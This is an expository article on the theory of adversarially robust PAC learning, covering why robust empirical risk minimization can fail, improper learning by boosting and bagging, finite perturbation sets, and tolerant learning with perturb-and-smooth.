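# Tolerant and probabilistic relaxations of worst-case robust learning

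## Learning classifiers that resist altered inputs

Adversarially robust learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies how an algorithm can learn from examples to classify inputs correctly even when someone alters those inputs after training. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Adversarial training, the defence that has worked best in practice, fits a network to altered versions of its training images. The network often classifies altered versions of those images correctly but fails on altered versions of new ones. Theorists have known since 2019 that, for some families of classifiers, no amount of data closes this gap.

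### Learning from samples

The usual framework is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984. An unknown probability distribution generates pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. The learner receives m independent pairs and outputs a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. This classifier is compared with the best one in a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on fresh pairs must be at most ε above that of the best classifier in H. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H makes no errors, so the output's error must be at most ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption.

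A convenient example is the class H of thresholds on the real line, which contains one classifier h_t for every real number t. The classifier h_t labels x as +1 if x ≥ t and −1 otherwise, just as a doctor might diagnose a condition whenever a blood value reaches some cutoff.

The number of examples needed to learn a class H depends on its VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of points that H "shatters", meaning that H can label the points in every possible way. Thresholds have v = 1 because they shatter any single point but no pair a < b, since no threshold gives +1 to a and −1 to b. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when v is finite, and the best learners need on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (v + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the member of H with the fewest errors on the sample,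 nearly matches these figures because of uniform convergence. Once m is large compared with v, the sample error of every member of H is simultaneously close to its true error, so the member with the lowest sample error has nearly the lowest true error in H.

### Adding an adversary

Suppose now that an adversary may replace each test input x with any point of a perturbation set U(x), which the learner knows. The training examples stay clean. The robust loss of a classifier on (x, y) is 1 if the classifier mislabels at least one point of U(x), no matter how many, and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average of this loss over the distribution.

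For thresholds, let U(x) be the interval from x − r to x + r. Then h_t has robust loss 0 on a positive example x exactly when x − r ≥ t, and on a negative example exactly when x + r < t. Suppose r = 1, with positive examples at 5 and 7 and negative examples at 0 and 2. Every threshold with 2 < t ≤ 5 classifies the clean sample correctly, but only those with 3 < t ≤ 4 do so robustly. If a positive and a negative example were 2r or less apart, no threshold would classify both robustly, and the problem would be agnostic.

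Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) chooses the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the sample. It is the idealized form of adversarial training. RERM is a proper learner, meaning it must output a member of H, whereas an improper learner may output any classifier. The distinction matters little in ordinary learning because ERM does so well. It also matters little for thresholds, because running ordinary ERM after shifting every positive example left by r and every negative one right by r gives the RERM solution.

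The robust loss class contains, for each h in H, the function that maps a labelled example to the robust loss of h on that example. If this class has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds for the robust loss, and RERM learns from a number of examples proportional to that dimension. For thresholds the dimension is 1, the same as for H itself. However, a simple H does not always have a simple robust loss class.

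### A simple class that no proper learner can learn

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, even in the realizable setting and with unlimited data. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls of a fixed radius, and only the hypothesis class H is unusual.

The construction uses n inputs, called centres, far enough apart that their balls do not overlap. The class has 2^n members, one for each subset B of the centres. For each centre in B, the classifier h_B has a private point in that centre's ball, different from the centre and from every other classifier's private points. The classifier h_B gives −1 to its private points and +1 to everything else, including the centres. With two centres there are four members: one that gives +1 everywhere, one with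 a private point in the first ball, one with a private point in the second, and one with a new private point in each.

This class cannot shatter any two points. If one of the points is not private to any member, every member gives it +1. If both are private to the same h_B, they always receive the same label. If they are private to different members, no member gives −1 to both. So v is at most 1. The robust loss class, however, shatters all n centres. On the centre x_i with label +1, h_B has robust loss 1 exactly when x_i belongs to B, because only then does the ball around x_i contain a point that h_B labels −1. Every subset B occurs, so the loss class produces all 2^n patterns on the centres. Since n was arbitrary, the gap between the two dimensions has no upper bound. This cannot happen with thresholds, because a threshold that fails on one positive input also fails on every positive input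 to its left.

A large loss class does not by itself rule out learning, so the proof needs one more step. Take 3m centres and keep only the members of the class that fail at exactly m of them. Choose 2m of the centres and let the data distribution be uniform over them, all with label +1. The problem is realizable because some member of the class fails only at the m centres that were not chosen. The learner receives m examples, which reveal at most m of the chosen centres. It must output a member of H, and every member fails at m centres, so it does best by placing all m failures at centres it has not seen. If the 2m centres are chosen at random, each unseen centre is among them with probability at least 1/2, so on average at least m/2 of the failures fall on chosen centres. The expected robust error is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Since this is an average over the choice of the 2m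 centres, the bound holds for some particular choice. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean at least 1/4 must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, and Montasser and colleagues state the result as this bound on the learner's robust error.

To obtain a single class for which no sample size is enough, the proof combines one such construction for each m, using separate groups of centres. The classifiers in one group label the centres of all the other groups −1, so choosing a classifier from the wrong group only increases the error. The VC dimension of the union is still at most 1.

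The example is easy for an improper learner. The classifier that gives +1 everywhere is not in H, but it needs no data and has zero robust error on every distribution over the 3m centres. A majority vote among any three members of the 3m-centre class also gives this classifier. The vote removes errors that no single member can avoid, because no two members output −1 at the same point.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) showed that proper learners can also fail on a natural class when the perturbation sets are contrived. The class consists of the linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance W of the origin. A sphere of radius slightly above W is cut into pieces, one for each subset of m inputs out of 3m, and U(x) is the union of all pieces whose subset contains x. Every classifier in the class gives +1 to some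 point on the sphere, and so fails on all m inputs in the subset for that point's piece. The same counting argument then applies. For linear classifiers with balls of a fixed radius, however, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal had shown in 2018 that RERM needs only about d/ε² examples in d dimensions, much as in ordinary learning. Whether a proper learner succeeds therefore depends on how H and U fit together, since neither a natural class nor natural perturbation sets is enough alone.

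### Learning by vote

Montasser and colleagues also proved that every class H of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for every choice of perturbation sets, if the learner may output a classifier outside H. Their method for the realizable setting combines boosting, which builds a strong classifier from the votes of weak ones, with sample compression, which bounds the error of any classifier determined by a few training examples.

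The method first treats every altered version of every training example as a separate labelled point. For any weighting of these points, running RERM on some group of about v training examples gives a classifier that errs on less than a third of the weight. Boosting repeatedly trains such classifiers, each time shifting weight toward the points that earlier ones got wrong, until at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every point. The majority vote is then robustly correct on the whole sample.

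Boosting needs a finite list of points, but there may be infinitely many altered points. Two altered points are interchangeable if every RERM output under consideration classifies them the same way, so the list needs only one of each kind. The number of kinds depends on the dual VC dimension v*, which is the VC dimension of H with points and classifiers exchanged, or the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label N ≥ v points in at most (eN/v)^v ways. Applied to the exchanged class, the lemma leaves at most (m/v)^(v·v*) kinds, up to constants inside the bracket. A random selection of about v* voters then reproduces the vote shares at every input to within 1/18, and since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority stays correct.

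The final classifier is thus a vote of about v* members of H, each of which RERM can rebuild from about v examples. Some number k of order v·v* of the training examples determines it completely. A fixed classifier with robust error above ε gets m − k fresh examples all robustly right with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k), and there are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples. Putting the two together, with probability at least 1 − δ the robust error is at most

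(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

Solving for m gives a sample size of order v·v*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, plus log(1/δ)/ε. In the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues first use RERM to find the largest part of the sample that some member of H classifies robustly, then boost on that part. The dependence on ε becomes 1/ε², with further logarithmic factors.

The quality of this bound depends on v*. For thresholds v* = 1, and for linear classifiers v* is of the same order as v. The class that defeats every proper learner has v = 1 and v* at most 3, so the improper learner needs only on the order of 1/ε examples, up to logarithms. In general, v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, and for classes that attain this value the bound is exponential in v. The procedure is also slow, making roughly m^v calls to RERM before boosting starts. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the exponential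 dependence was necessary. It remained until 2026, when *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and, independently, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed v* from the sample size.

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose H contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary can turn any input into any other. Every non-constant classifier then makes a robust error on every example. In the realizable case, one of the two constant classifiers has no robust error, and a single example shows which. A stronger adversary can make learning easier because it can also raise the lowest robust error in H, which is the benchmark for the learner.

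### When perturbation sets are finite

RERM does work if the adversary has a limited number of perturbations to choose from. If every U(x) contains at most k points, with k at least 2, then the robust loss class has VC dimension of order v log k.

The proof is short. Suppose the loss class shatters n labelled examples, and assume n ≥ v, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. Let T be the union of their perturbation sets, at most nk points. The robust losses of h on the n examples depend only on the labels that h gives to T. Two members of H with different loss patterns must therefore label T differently, and as there are 2^n patterns, H must label T in at least 2^n ways. By Sauer's lemma it can do so in at most (enk/v)^v ways. Hence

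n ≤ v · log₂(enk/v).

Although n appears on both sides, the logarithm grows slowly, so n is at most v(2 log₂ k + 4). Bhattacharjee and colleagues give this argument with a looser bound on the number of labellings, (nk)^v, and get v log(vk). The sharper form of Sauer's lemma removes the v inside the logarithm.

The lemma gives uniform convergence for the robust loss, so RERM learns from about (v log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, it needs about v log k/ε examples, up to a factor logarithmic in 1/ε, plus log(1/δ)/ε.

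*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022) gives a sample bound that grows slightly faster than kv/ε². Montasser and colleagues had already reduced the dependence on k to little more than log k in 2019, but only with an improper learner, and they did not know whether a proper learner could match it. RERM, which is proper, does match it, and Montasser (2026) credits Attias and colleagues with the analysis. A proper learner cannot do better than log k in general. In the 2019 construction, each centre has 2^(n−1) nearby points of its own. If each ball is reduced to those points and the centre, so that k = 2^(n−1) + 1, the loss class still shatters all n centres, and its dimension is therefore at least n = 1 + log₂(k − 1).

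A ball contains infinitely many points, so the lemma does not apply to it directly. Sometimes a few points can stand in for the whole set. For thresholds, two are enough, because h_t gives +1 to the entire interval around x if it does so at the left end, and −1 to the entire interval if it does so at the right end. In d dimensions, a grid cannot always stand in for the ball, because the 2019 construction can place a private point between the grid points however fine the grid. The grid's size would be acceptable, since a grid of spacing s in a ball of radius r has roughly (r/s)^d points, which makes log k about d·log(r/s). This approach can rescue RERM only if a single isolated bad point no longer decides the outcome.

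### Three things to change

Three parts of the 2019 theorem can be changed: the form of the output, the benchmark and the loss. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro changed the output, letting the learner leave H while keeping the worst-case loss and the original benchmark, and the 2026 papers follow them. In 2022, Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner changed the benchmark by introducing tolerance, which compares a learner facing perturbations of radius r only with the best member of H at the larger radius (1+γ)r. Alexander Robey and colleagues changed the loss in the same year, counting an error only when a classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of random perturbations of the input. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2023), Raman, Subedi and Tewari found that switching to Robey's loss is not enough on its own to make proper learning possible again.

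## Keeping the worst case and allowing any classifier as output

Leaving both the loss and the benchmark alone costs nothing in training examples. For every class H of VC dimension v and every choice of perturbation sets, some learner comes within ε of the lowest robust error in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, from about

(v + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting, and
(v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic setting.

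Here "about" means up to a constant factor that is the same for all classes, perturbation sets and distributions. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the same two expressions as the optimal rates for ordinary learning. No bound that holds for every U can be lower, because it must cover U(x) = {x}, where the adversary changes nothing.

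Montasser proved the realizable bound in August 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri followed in September with an independent proof of both bounds that uses a different argument. All three worked on their proofs with AI models. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

### Bagging RERM

Both learners use bagging (bootstrap aggregation), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains one algorithm on many random parts of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Larsen proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2023) that bagging ERM reaches the optimal rate in ordinary realizable learning. The vote saves only a logarithmic factor there because ERM alone is already close to optimal. It matters far more in robust learning, where RERM alone can fail with any number of examples.

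Montasser's learner puts the m training examples in a fixed order. To build each voter, it picks a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws a bootstrap sample of t examples with replacement from the first t in the order, and runs RERM on that sample. Each sample repeats some examples and misses about 37% of the first t. After building enough voters, the learner labels every point by their majority vote.

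Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it kept. The exact version runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample and gives every point the majority label, with ties going to +1. Running RERM on all the subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of them approximates the vote, and the number of subsets needed depends on the dual VC dimension v*. So v* still affects the computation, but no longer the number of training examples needed.

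In both methods the RERM runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas the 2019 boosting method has to run its rounds in sequence.

### Why many RERMs succeed where one fails

Montasser's explanation turns on the order of two operations, picking the worst altered point and averaging over training samples. Let f_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S of m examples, and let (x, y) be a fresh example. Consider two quantities, each averaged over (x, y):

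P is the share of samples S for which f_S errs somewhere in U(x), and Q is the largest share, over points z in U(x), of samples S for which f_S errs at z.

P is the expected robust error of a single RERM. The adversary chooses z after seeing f_S, so each f_S can fail at a different point, and all of these failures count toward P. For Q, the adversary must choose one z to use against all the f_S. In the 2019 construction, P is at least 1/4 for every m. Q, however, always falls to zero at a rate of v/m, up to a logarithmic factor. A majority vote errs at z only if at least half of the voters err there, so a vote among many f_S has robust error at most 2Q.

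To see why Q is small, suppose the adversary fixes a rule φ before seeing any data and replaces each x by a single point φ(x) of U(x). Robust learning against this rule is ordinary learning on the inputs φ(x). Each h in H has a set of examples on which it errs after the replacement, and the collection of these sets has VC dimension at most v. RERM makes no such error on its own sample, since its output is correct on all of U(x) for every training example. The ordinary theorem for consistent classifiers then bounds the expected error at φ(x) by order v/m, up to a logarithm. This bound also covers the rule that sends x to the point of U(x) where f_S errs for the largest share of samples S, because that rule depends on the distribution but not on any particular sample. For P, the rule would have to send x to a point where one particular f_S errs, so it would depend on S and the argument would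 no longer apply.

The class that defeats every proper learner is a simple example of this. Each member h_B fails on a third of the centres, but no two members fail at the same point, so the binomial-bagging vote can fail at a centre only if more than half of the subsets return the same h_B. RERM never returns h_B for a subset that contains an example on which h_B fails, and each example belongs to half of the subsets. This h_B must therefore be robustly correct on the whole sample, including the examples that were absent when RERM chose it.

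The examples left out of a subset A act as a test set for h_A. The probability that h_A has robust error above ε and gets all m − |A| of them right is at most (1 − ε)^(m−|A|). Averaged over all subsets, this bound is (1 − ε/2)^m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than half of the subsets yield such a classifier is at most 2(1 − ε/2)^m. With 100 examples and ε = 1/4, which is the expected error that no proper learner can avoid, this is about 3 in a million.

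The bound on Q assumes that each voter trains on a fresh sample, but a real learner has only one sample to reuse. Montasser handles this by treating m + 1 examples as the whole population and drawing m of them with replacement. A given example is absent from the draw with probability at least 1/e, and RERM can err on it only when it is absent. So for any altered version of that example, the share of draws on which RERM errs is at most e times as large among the draws that miss the example as among all draws. The bound therefore carries over to bootstrap samples with a larger constant. A recent sharpening of the ordinary theorem removes the logarithm by bounding the average square of the share of errors.

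### Counting the mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the same rate with little more than Sauer's lemma. They start with any m labelled examples that some member of H classifies robustly. For each example, they build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether it makes a robust error on the one left out. They prove that the number of errors q is at most 60v, for every m and every choice of perturbation sets.

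**A fixed witness for each mistake.** If the vote built without example i errs on that example, it errs at some point of U(x_i). We fix one such point, z_i, as the witness for that mistake. The rest of the proof uses only these q witnesses, so the size of the perturbation sets doesn't matter.

**Many subsets err.** There are 2^(m−1) subsets without example i, and at least half of them give a classifier that mislabels z_i. That is at least 2^(m−2) subsets, or a quarter of all 2^m. Since this is true of each witness, the classifier h_A from a randomly chosen subset A mislabels at least q/4 witnesses on average. Let p be the share of subsets whose classifier mislabels at least q/5 witnesses. None of these classifiers mislabels more than q, and the others mislabel fewer than q/5, so the average is at most pq + (1 − p)q/5. Hence

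1/4 ≤ 1/5 + 4p/5,

which gives p ≥ 1/16.

**Few error patterns are possible.** For each subset A, record which witnesses h_A mislabels. If q ≥ v, Sauer's lemma allows H to label the q witnesses in at most (eq/v)^v ways, so there are at most that many patterns. The subsets that mislabel at least q/5 witnesses number at least 2^m/16. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

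2^m / (16·(eq/v)^v)

of them.

**Each pattern comes from a limited number of subsets.** RERM's output is robustly correct on every example in its training set, so if h_A mislabels z_i, then A does not contain example i. All the subsets that produce a given pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, so there are at most 2^(m−q/5) of them.

Comparing the two counts cancels 2^m and leaves

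2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially in q, and the right side only like a power of q. Writing q = xv and taking the v-th root of both sides gives 2^(x/5) ≤ 16ex, since 16^(1/v) ≤ 16. This inequality fails at x = 60, where the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, and the gap widens as x grows. So q is less than 60v. If q < v, this bound is immediate.

A fresh test example is statistically the same as a held-out training example, so the expected robust error of a vote built from m examples is at most 60v/(m + 1). For v = 10 and m = 60,000, this is about 1%. The constant 60 has to cover v = 1, where the factor 16 has the largest effect. Solving the inequality directly for v = 10 gives at most about 35v mistakes and an expected robust error below 0.6%.

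The 2019 compression bound gives no guarantee at this sample size if v* takes its largest value, 2,047. In that case k = v·v* = 20,470, and the bound is above 1 even with every hidden constant set to 1. It falls to 1% only at about 36 million examples.

When U(x) = {x}, the same count gives a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary realizable learning, which Hanneke first obtained in 2016 with a more complicated algorithm.

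### Unlucky samples and noisy data

A bound on the expected error still allows a large error on an unlucky sample. To control this, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a vote f_t from the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and take the majority of these votes. Example t + 1 is a fresh test of f_t. They combine these tests with the bound of 60v, using a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust error of the f_t is at most of order (v + log(1/δ))/m. If the final majority errs at some point, at least half of the f_t err there too, so its robust error is at most twice the average. Setting this bound equal to ε gives the realizable rate. Montasser chooses t at random for the same reason.

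In the agnostic setting, RERM may mislabel examples that it trained on, and a simple majority vote is too crude. The score of a point is the share of voters that label it +1. Hanneke and Shaeiri compute the binomial-bagging score from the first t examples for every t from m/3 to 2m/3 and average these scores. They then choose the cutoff u that gives the fewest robust errors on the last third of the sample. The final classifier outputs +1 wherever the average score is at least u.

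A learned cutoff gives a better guarantee than a fixed cutoff of 1/2. If the adversary can push the score of a negative example up to 0.3, or the score of a positive one down to 0.7, then 30% of the cutoffs between 0 and 1 misclassify that example. In general, if the adversary can move the score a distance s from the correct end of the scale, a share s of the cutoffs fail. Some cutoff therefore has a robust error no higher than the average of s over the distribution, whereas the fixed cutoff of 1/2 may have up to twice that. Learning the cutoff from held-out data is easy because cutoffs form a class of VC dimension 1.

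Finally, the proof bounds the average of s by again comparing the examples inside a random subset with those outside it. RERM makes no more robust errors inside the subset than the best member of H does. By ordinary uniform convergence, the errors at the fixed witnesses outside the subset exceed those inside by at most order √(vm). Dividing by m gives an excess error of order √(v/m), which is why the agnostic rate contains 1/ε².

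A refinement of this argument gives a bound that covers both settings. If R* is the lowest robust error in H, the learner's robust error is at most

R* + C·(√(R*·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m).

When R* = 0, this is the realizable bound. When R* = 1%, v = 10 and m = 60,000, the excess in the bound is about 0.15 percentage points, ignoring C and the δ terms, compared with 1.3 points for √(v/m).

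Montasser's agnostic learner follows the 2019 approach, except that it boosts the bagging learner. The resulting bound has a factor of log² m under the square root, so only Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain the sharp agnostic rate.

### What the vote gives up

The output is a vote of many members of H and usually lies outside H. Thresholds are an exception, because the majority of several thresholds is the median threshold. But a majority of three linear classifiers in the plane generally has a bent boundary that no single line can reproduce. Anyone who chose H because its members are small, fast or easy to inspect loses those advantages, and each prediction from a vote of neural networks requires running every network. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method converts the vote into a single member of H only when H has a finite projection number, a combinatorial condition that some simple classes fail.

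The theorems also assume that RERM solves its optimization problem exactly, while adversarial training only approximates a solution. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones, but they leave this to future work and report no experiments.

Even with equal rates, a robust learner can need more examples than an ordinary learner on a particular distribution. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a mixture of two d-dimensional Gaussians on which an ordinary learner needs a constant number of examples, while a robust learner needs at least order √d/log d. This is consistent with the 2026 bounds, which compare worst cases over distributions. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have v of order d, so an ordinary learner needs about d/ε examples on its hardest distribution, well above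 the robust learner's lower bound on the Gaussian mixture.

For a particular pair of H and U, the sample complexity may also be much lower than v/ε, for example when the adversary can turn any input into any other. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already constructed a learner that is optimal for each pair. They conjectured that the VC dimension bounds its sample complexity, and Montasser's leave-one-out bound confirms this. Finding an exact formula for the sample complexity of each pair remains an open problem.

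### What remains of the case for tolerance

Much of the original case for a weaker benchmark was about sample size. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2023), Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner contrasted their bound, linear in v, with the setting without tolerance, where no bound polynomial in v was then known. They made the same contrast in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning With Tolerance* (2025). About a year later, a bound polynomial in v was known without tolerance too.

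The new bounds apply to tolerant learning without further work. A classifier that resists every perturbation of radius (1+γ)r also resists every perturbation of radius r, so the lowest robust error in H at the larger radius is never below the lowest at the smaller one. Any learner that competes with the best member of H at radius r therefore meets the tolerant guarantee too, for every γ. By Montasser's account, the best earlier tolerant bound in the realizable setting was, up to further logarithms,

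(v·(log v + d·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

For small colour images with d = 3,072 and a tolerance of γ = 0.1, the factor multiplying v is about 7,400. Bagging replaces this factor with a constant and needs no tolerance. For perturbation sets of at most k points, bagging also removes the factor log k, which RERM without bagging still needs.

This reasoning does not carry over to probabilistic robustness. The probabilistic loss excludes some errors that the worst-case loss counts, so the best member of H may have a much lower error under the probabilistic loss. A learner that matches the lowest worst-case error in H may still not match this lower error.

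There are still reasons to study tolerance apart from sample size. Ashtiani and colleagues also argued that the radius r is usually somewhat arbitrary, so it is odd to insist on matching the best classifier for exactly that radius. They also wanted simpler learners, closer to what practitioners do, and a weaker benchmark may allow a learner that outputs a single member of H or calls RERM fewer times.

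## Competing with the best classifier for a larger radius

A tolerant learner faces perturbations of radius r, but it only has to match the best member of H at radius (1+γ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues proposed this benchmark because the radius is usually a guess. People believe that small changes to an input should not change its label, but they rarely know what counts as small. The standard guarantee fixes one radius and requires the learner to come as close as we like to the lowest error for it, which they describe as "a target that was picked somewhat arbitrarily to begin with". For example, someone who protects images against changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel would rarely object to 9 instead, which corresponds to γ = 1/8.

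### The guarantee

Let U(x) be the ball of radius r around x and V(x) the ball of radius (1+γ)r. Write R_U(f) and R_V(f) for the robust error of a classifier f on these two sets, and R_U(H) and R_V(H) for the lowest such errors in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output f of a tolerant learner must satisfy

R_U(f) ≤ R_V(H) + ε.

The number of examples may depend on γ but not on r. The tolerantly realizable setting assumes R_V(H) = 0. The guarantee is weaker than the non-tolerant one by R_V(H) − R_U(H). Ashtiani and colleagues treat this difference as the slack that a user accepts by finding either radius acceptable.

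The threshold example from the introduction shows how the benchmark depends on γ. With r = 1, positive examples at 5 and 7, and negative ones at 0 and 2, every threshold t with 3 < t ≤ 4 is robustly correct. At γ = 0.25 the larger radius is 1.25, and the thresholds with 3.25 < t ≤ 3.75 are still robustly correct on all four examples, so the benchmark is 0. At γ = 0.6 the larger radius is 1.6, and no threshold is robustly correct on both 2 and 5, so the best one fails on one example in four. The learner is then also allowed to fail on one in four, although a perfect threshold exists at radius 1.

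Tolerance can also be understood as adding noise to the adversary's choice. The adversary picks a point z in U(x) as before, but the classifier receives a random point from the ball of radius γr around z. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used the same idea in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm is usually fast although rare inputs make it slow. In online learning, where an adversary supplies the inputs one by one, such noise makes the difficulty depend again on the VC dimension rather than the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite even for thresholds on the real line.

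Learning against the blurred adversary is very close to the tolerant problem but not identical to it, although Ashtiani and colleagues call it exactly the tolerant problem. Let b(h) be the average probability that h errs when the adversary chooses the best z and the blur follows. Every blurred point lies in V(x), so b(h) ≤ R_V(h). Smoothing h gives each point z the majority label of h in the ball of radius γr around z. If the smoothed classifier errs at z, then h errs on at least half of that ball, so the smoothed classifier's worst-case robust error at radius r is at most 2b(h). The benchmark R_V(H), however, still counts a single misclassified point anywhere in V(x) as an error, even though the blurred adversary can almost never hit such a point.

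### Perturb once, train, smooth

Programmers trained handwriting recognizers on randomly altered copies of their data as early as 1996. Smoothing a trained classifier became popular around 2019 as a way to certify that every point within some radius of an input gets the same label. Practitioners were combining the two steps, an approach known as perturb-and-smooth, before Ashtiani and colleagues gave it its first PAC guarantee in 2022.

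Their version replaces each training input x_i with one random point of V(x_i) and keeps the label. It runs a non-robust learner such as ERM on the altered sample to get a classifier h, then outputs h smoothed over balls of radius γr.

The proof rests on a comparison of volumes. Take any z in U(x). Since z is within r of x, the ball of radius γr around z lies inside V(x). Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the small ball fills a share 1/K of V(x), where

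K = (1 + 1/γ)^d.

Suppose h mislabels a fraction s of V(x). Even if all of these mistakes fall inside the small ball, they cover at most a fraction sK of it. If s ≤ 1/(3K), h is wrong on at most a third of the small ball, so the smoothed classifier is right at z. This holds for every z in U(x), so the smoothed classifier is robustly correct on x.

It remains to show that s is small for most inputs. The altered sample comes from a distribution that draws (x, y) and then a random point of V(x). In the tolerantly realizable setting some member of H makes no errors on this distribution, so an ordinary learner reaches error ε₀ from about (v + log(1/δ))/ε₀ examples. That error is the average of s over the inputs. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean ε₀ reaches 1/(3K) with probability at most 3Kε₀. Setting ε₀ = ε/(3K) makes the robust error at most ε, and the number of examples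 becomes about

3K·(v + log(1/δ))/ε.

For d = 10 and γ = 1, K is 2^10 = 1,024, so the method needs about 3,000 times as many examples as an ordinary learner. For γ = 0.1, K is 11^10, or about 26 billion, and the factor is 78 billion. For small colour images with d = 3,072, K has 925 digits even at γ = 1. Ashtiani and colleagues also prove the result for general metric spaces, with a constant multiple of the doubling dimension in place of d. The doubling dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius balls it takes to cover a ball.

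The factor K is more than an artefact of the proof. Let every example be the same input x with label +1, and let H contain two classifiers. The first gives +1 everywhere. The second gives −1 inside the ball of radius γr around some point z at distance r from x, and +1 elsewhere. The second classifier misclassifies a random copy of x with probability 1/K, so an ERM that breaks ties the wrong way keeps choosing it until it has seen about K examples. Smoothing cannot fix this classifier, because it is wrong on the whole ball around z. RERM with V(x) as the perturbation set would reject it after a single example.

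The method's computational advantage is that training takes one run of an ordinary learner, with no search for worst-case perturbations. Prediction is slower because the majority over a ball can't be computed exactly, but a random sample of points from the ball estimates it well. The margin between one third and one half keeps the sample small. When the classifier is wrong on at most a third of the ball, the majority vote of 250 random points is wrong with probability below one in a million.

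### Why smoothing needs room

Ashtiani and colleagues use thresholds to show that perturb-and-smooth can fail when there is no tolerance. In their example, a negative point at −1 and a positive point at 1 each have probability 1/2, and U(x) is the open interval of radius 1 around x. The adversary can move the negative point anywhere between −2 and 0 and the positive point anywhere between 0 and 2. The threshold at 0 therefore has robust error 0, and every other threshold has robust error 1/2.

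Without tolerance, the method draws its random copies from U(x). The copies leave a gap around 0, and ERM may place the threshold anywhere in the gap. A rule that picks one of the copies, or the midpoint between two of them, has probability zero of picking exactly 0, regardless of the number of examples. Smoothing does not help, because the majority label of a threshold over an interval centred at z is its label at z.

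At radius 1 + γ the two intervals overlap, so no threshold is correct on both, and the learner trivially meets the benchmark of 1/2. The guarantee is more informative if the examples sit at −1.1 and 1.1 and γ = 0.1. The benchmark is then 0, and every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is robustly correct at radius 1. ERM will choose one of these thresholds once each side has a copy within 0.1 of the origin. A copy of either example lands that close with probability 0.1/2.2, or about 4.5%, so after 300 examples both sides have one with probability above 99%.

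In higher dimensions the difficulty is partly geometric. If z lies on the edge of U(x), less than half of any small ball around z lies inside U(x). A classifier that is correct on all of U(x) can therefore be wrong on most of the ball, so smoothing it by majority vote would create an error at z. Tolerance prevents this because the benchmark classifier must also be correct in the shell around U(x), which contains the rest of the ball.

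### Boosting away the exponential factor

Perturb-and-smooth needs many samples because the ordinary learner has to reach an error of ε/(3K). Boosting can reach very small training errors with few voters, since the error falls exponentially with their number. The other learner in the 2022 paper uses boosting inside a compression argument like that of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro.

Suppose some member of H is correct on all of V(x_i) for every one of m training examples x_i. Treat every point in these m balls as a labelled point, and give each ball total weight 1/m. A vote g with weighted error at most 1/(3Km) over the whole collection then errs on at most a 1/(3K) fraction of any single ball. By the volume comparison, the smoothed version of g is robustly correct at radius r on all m examples.

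If each voter errs on at most a third of the current weight, the error of a majority of T voters is at most e^(−T/18). Ashtiani and colleagues use

T = 18·ln(6Km) = 18·(ln(6m) + d·ln(1 + 1/γ)),

which leaves half of the permitted error for replacing the infinite collection with a finite one. The logarithm turns K into a term linear in d. For d = 10 and m = 10,000, the formula gives 323 voters at γ = 1 and 630 at γ = 0.1. The same change in γ multiplies the cost of perturb-and-smooth by about 25 million.

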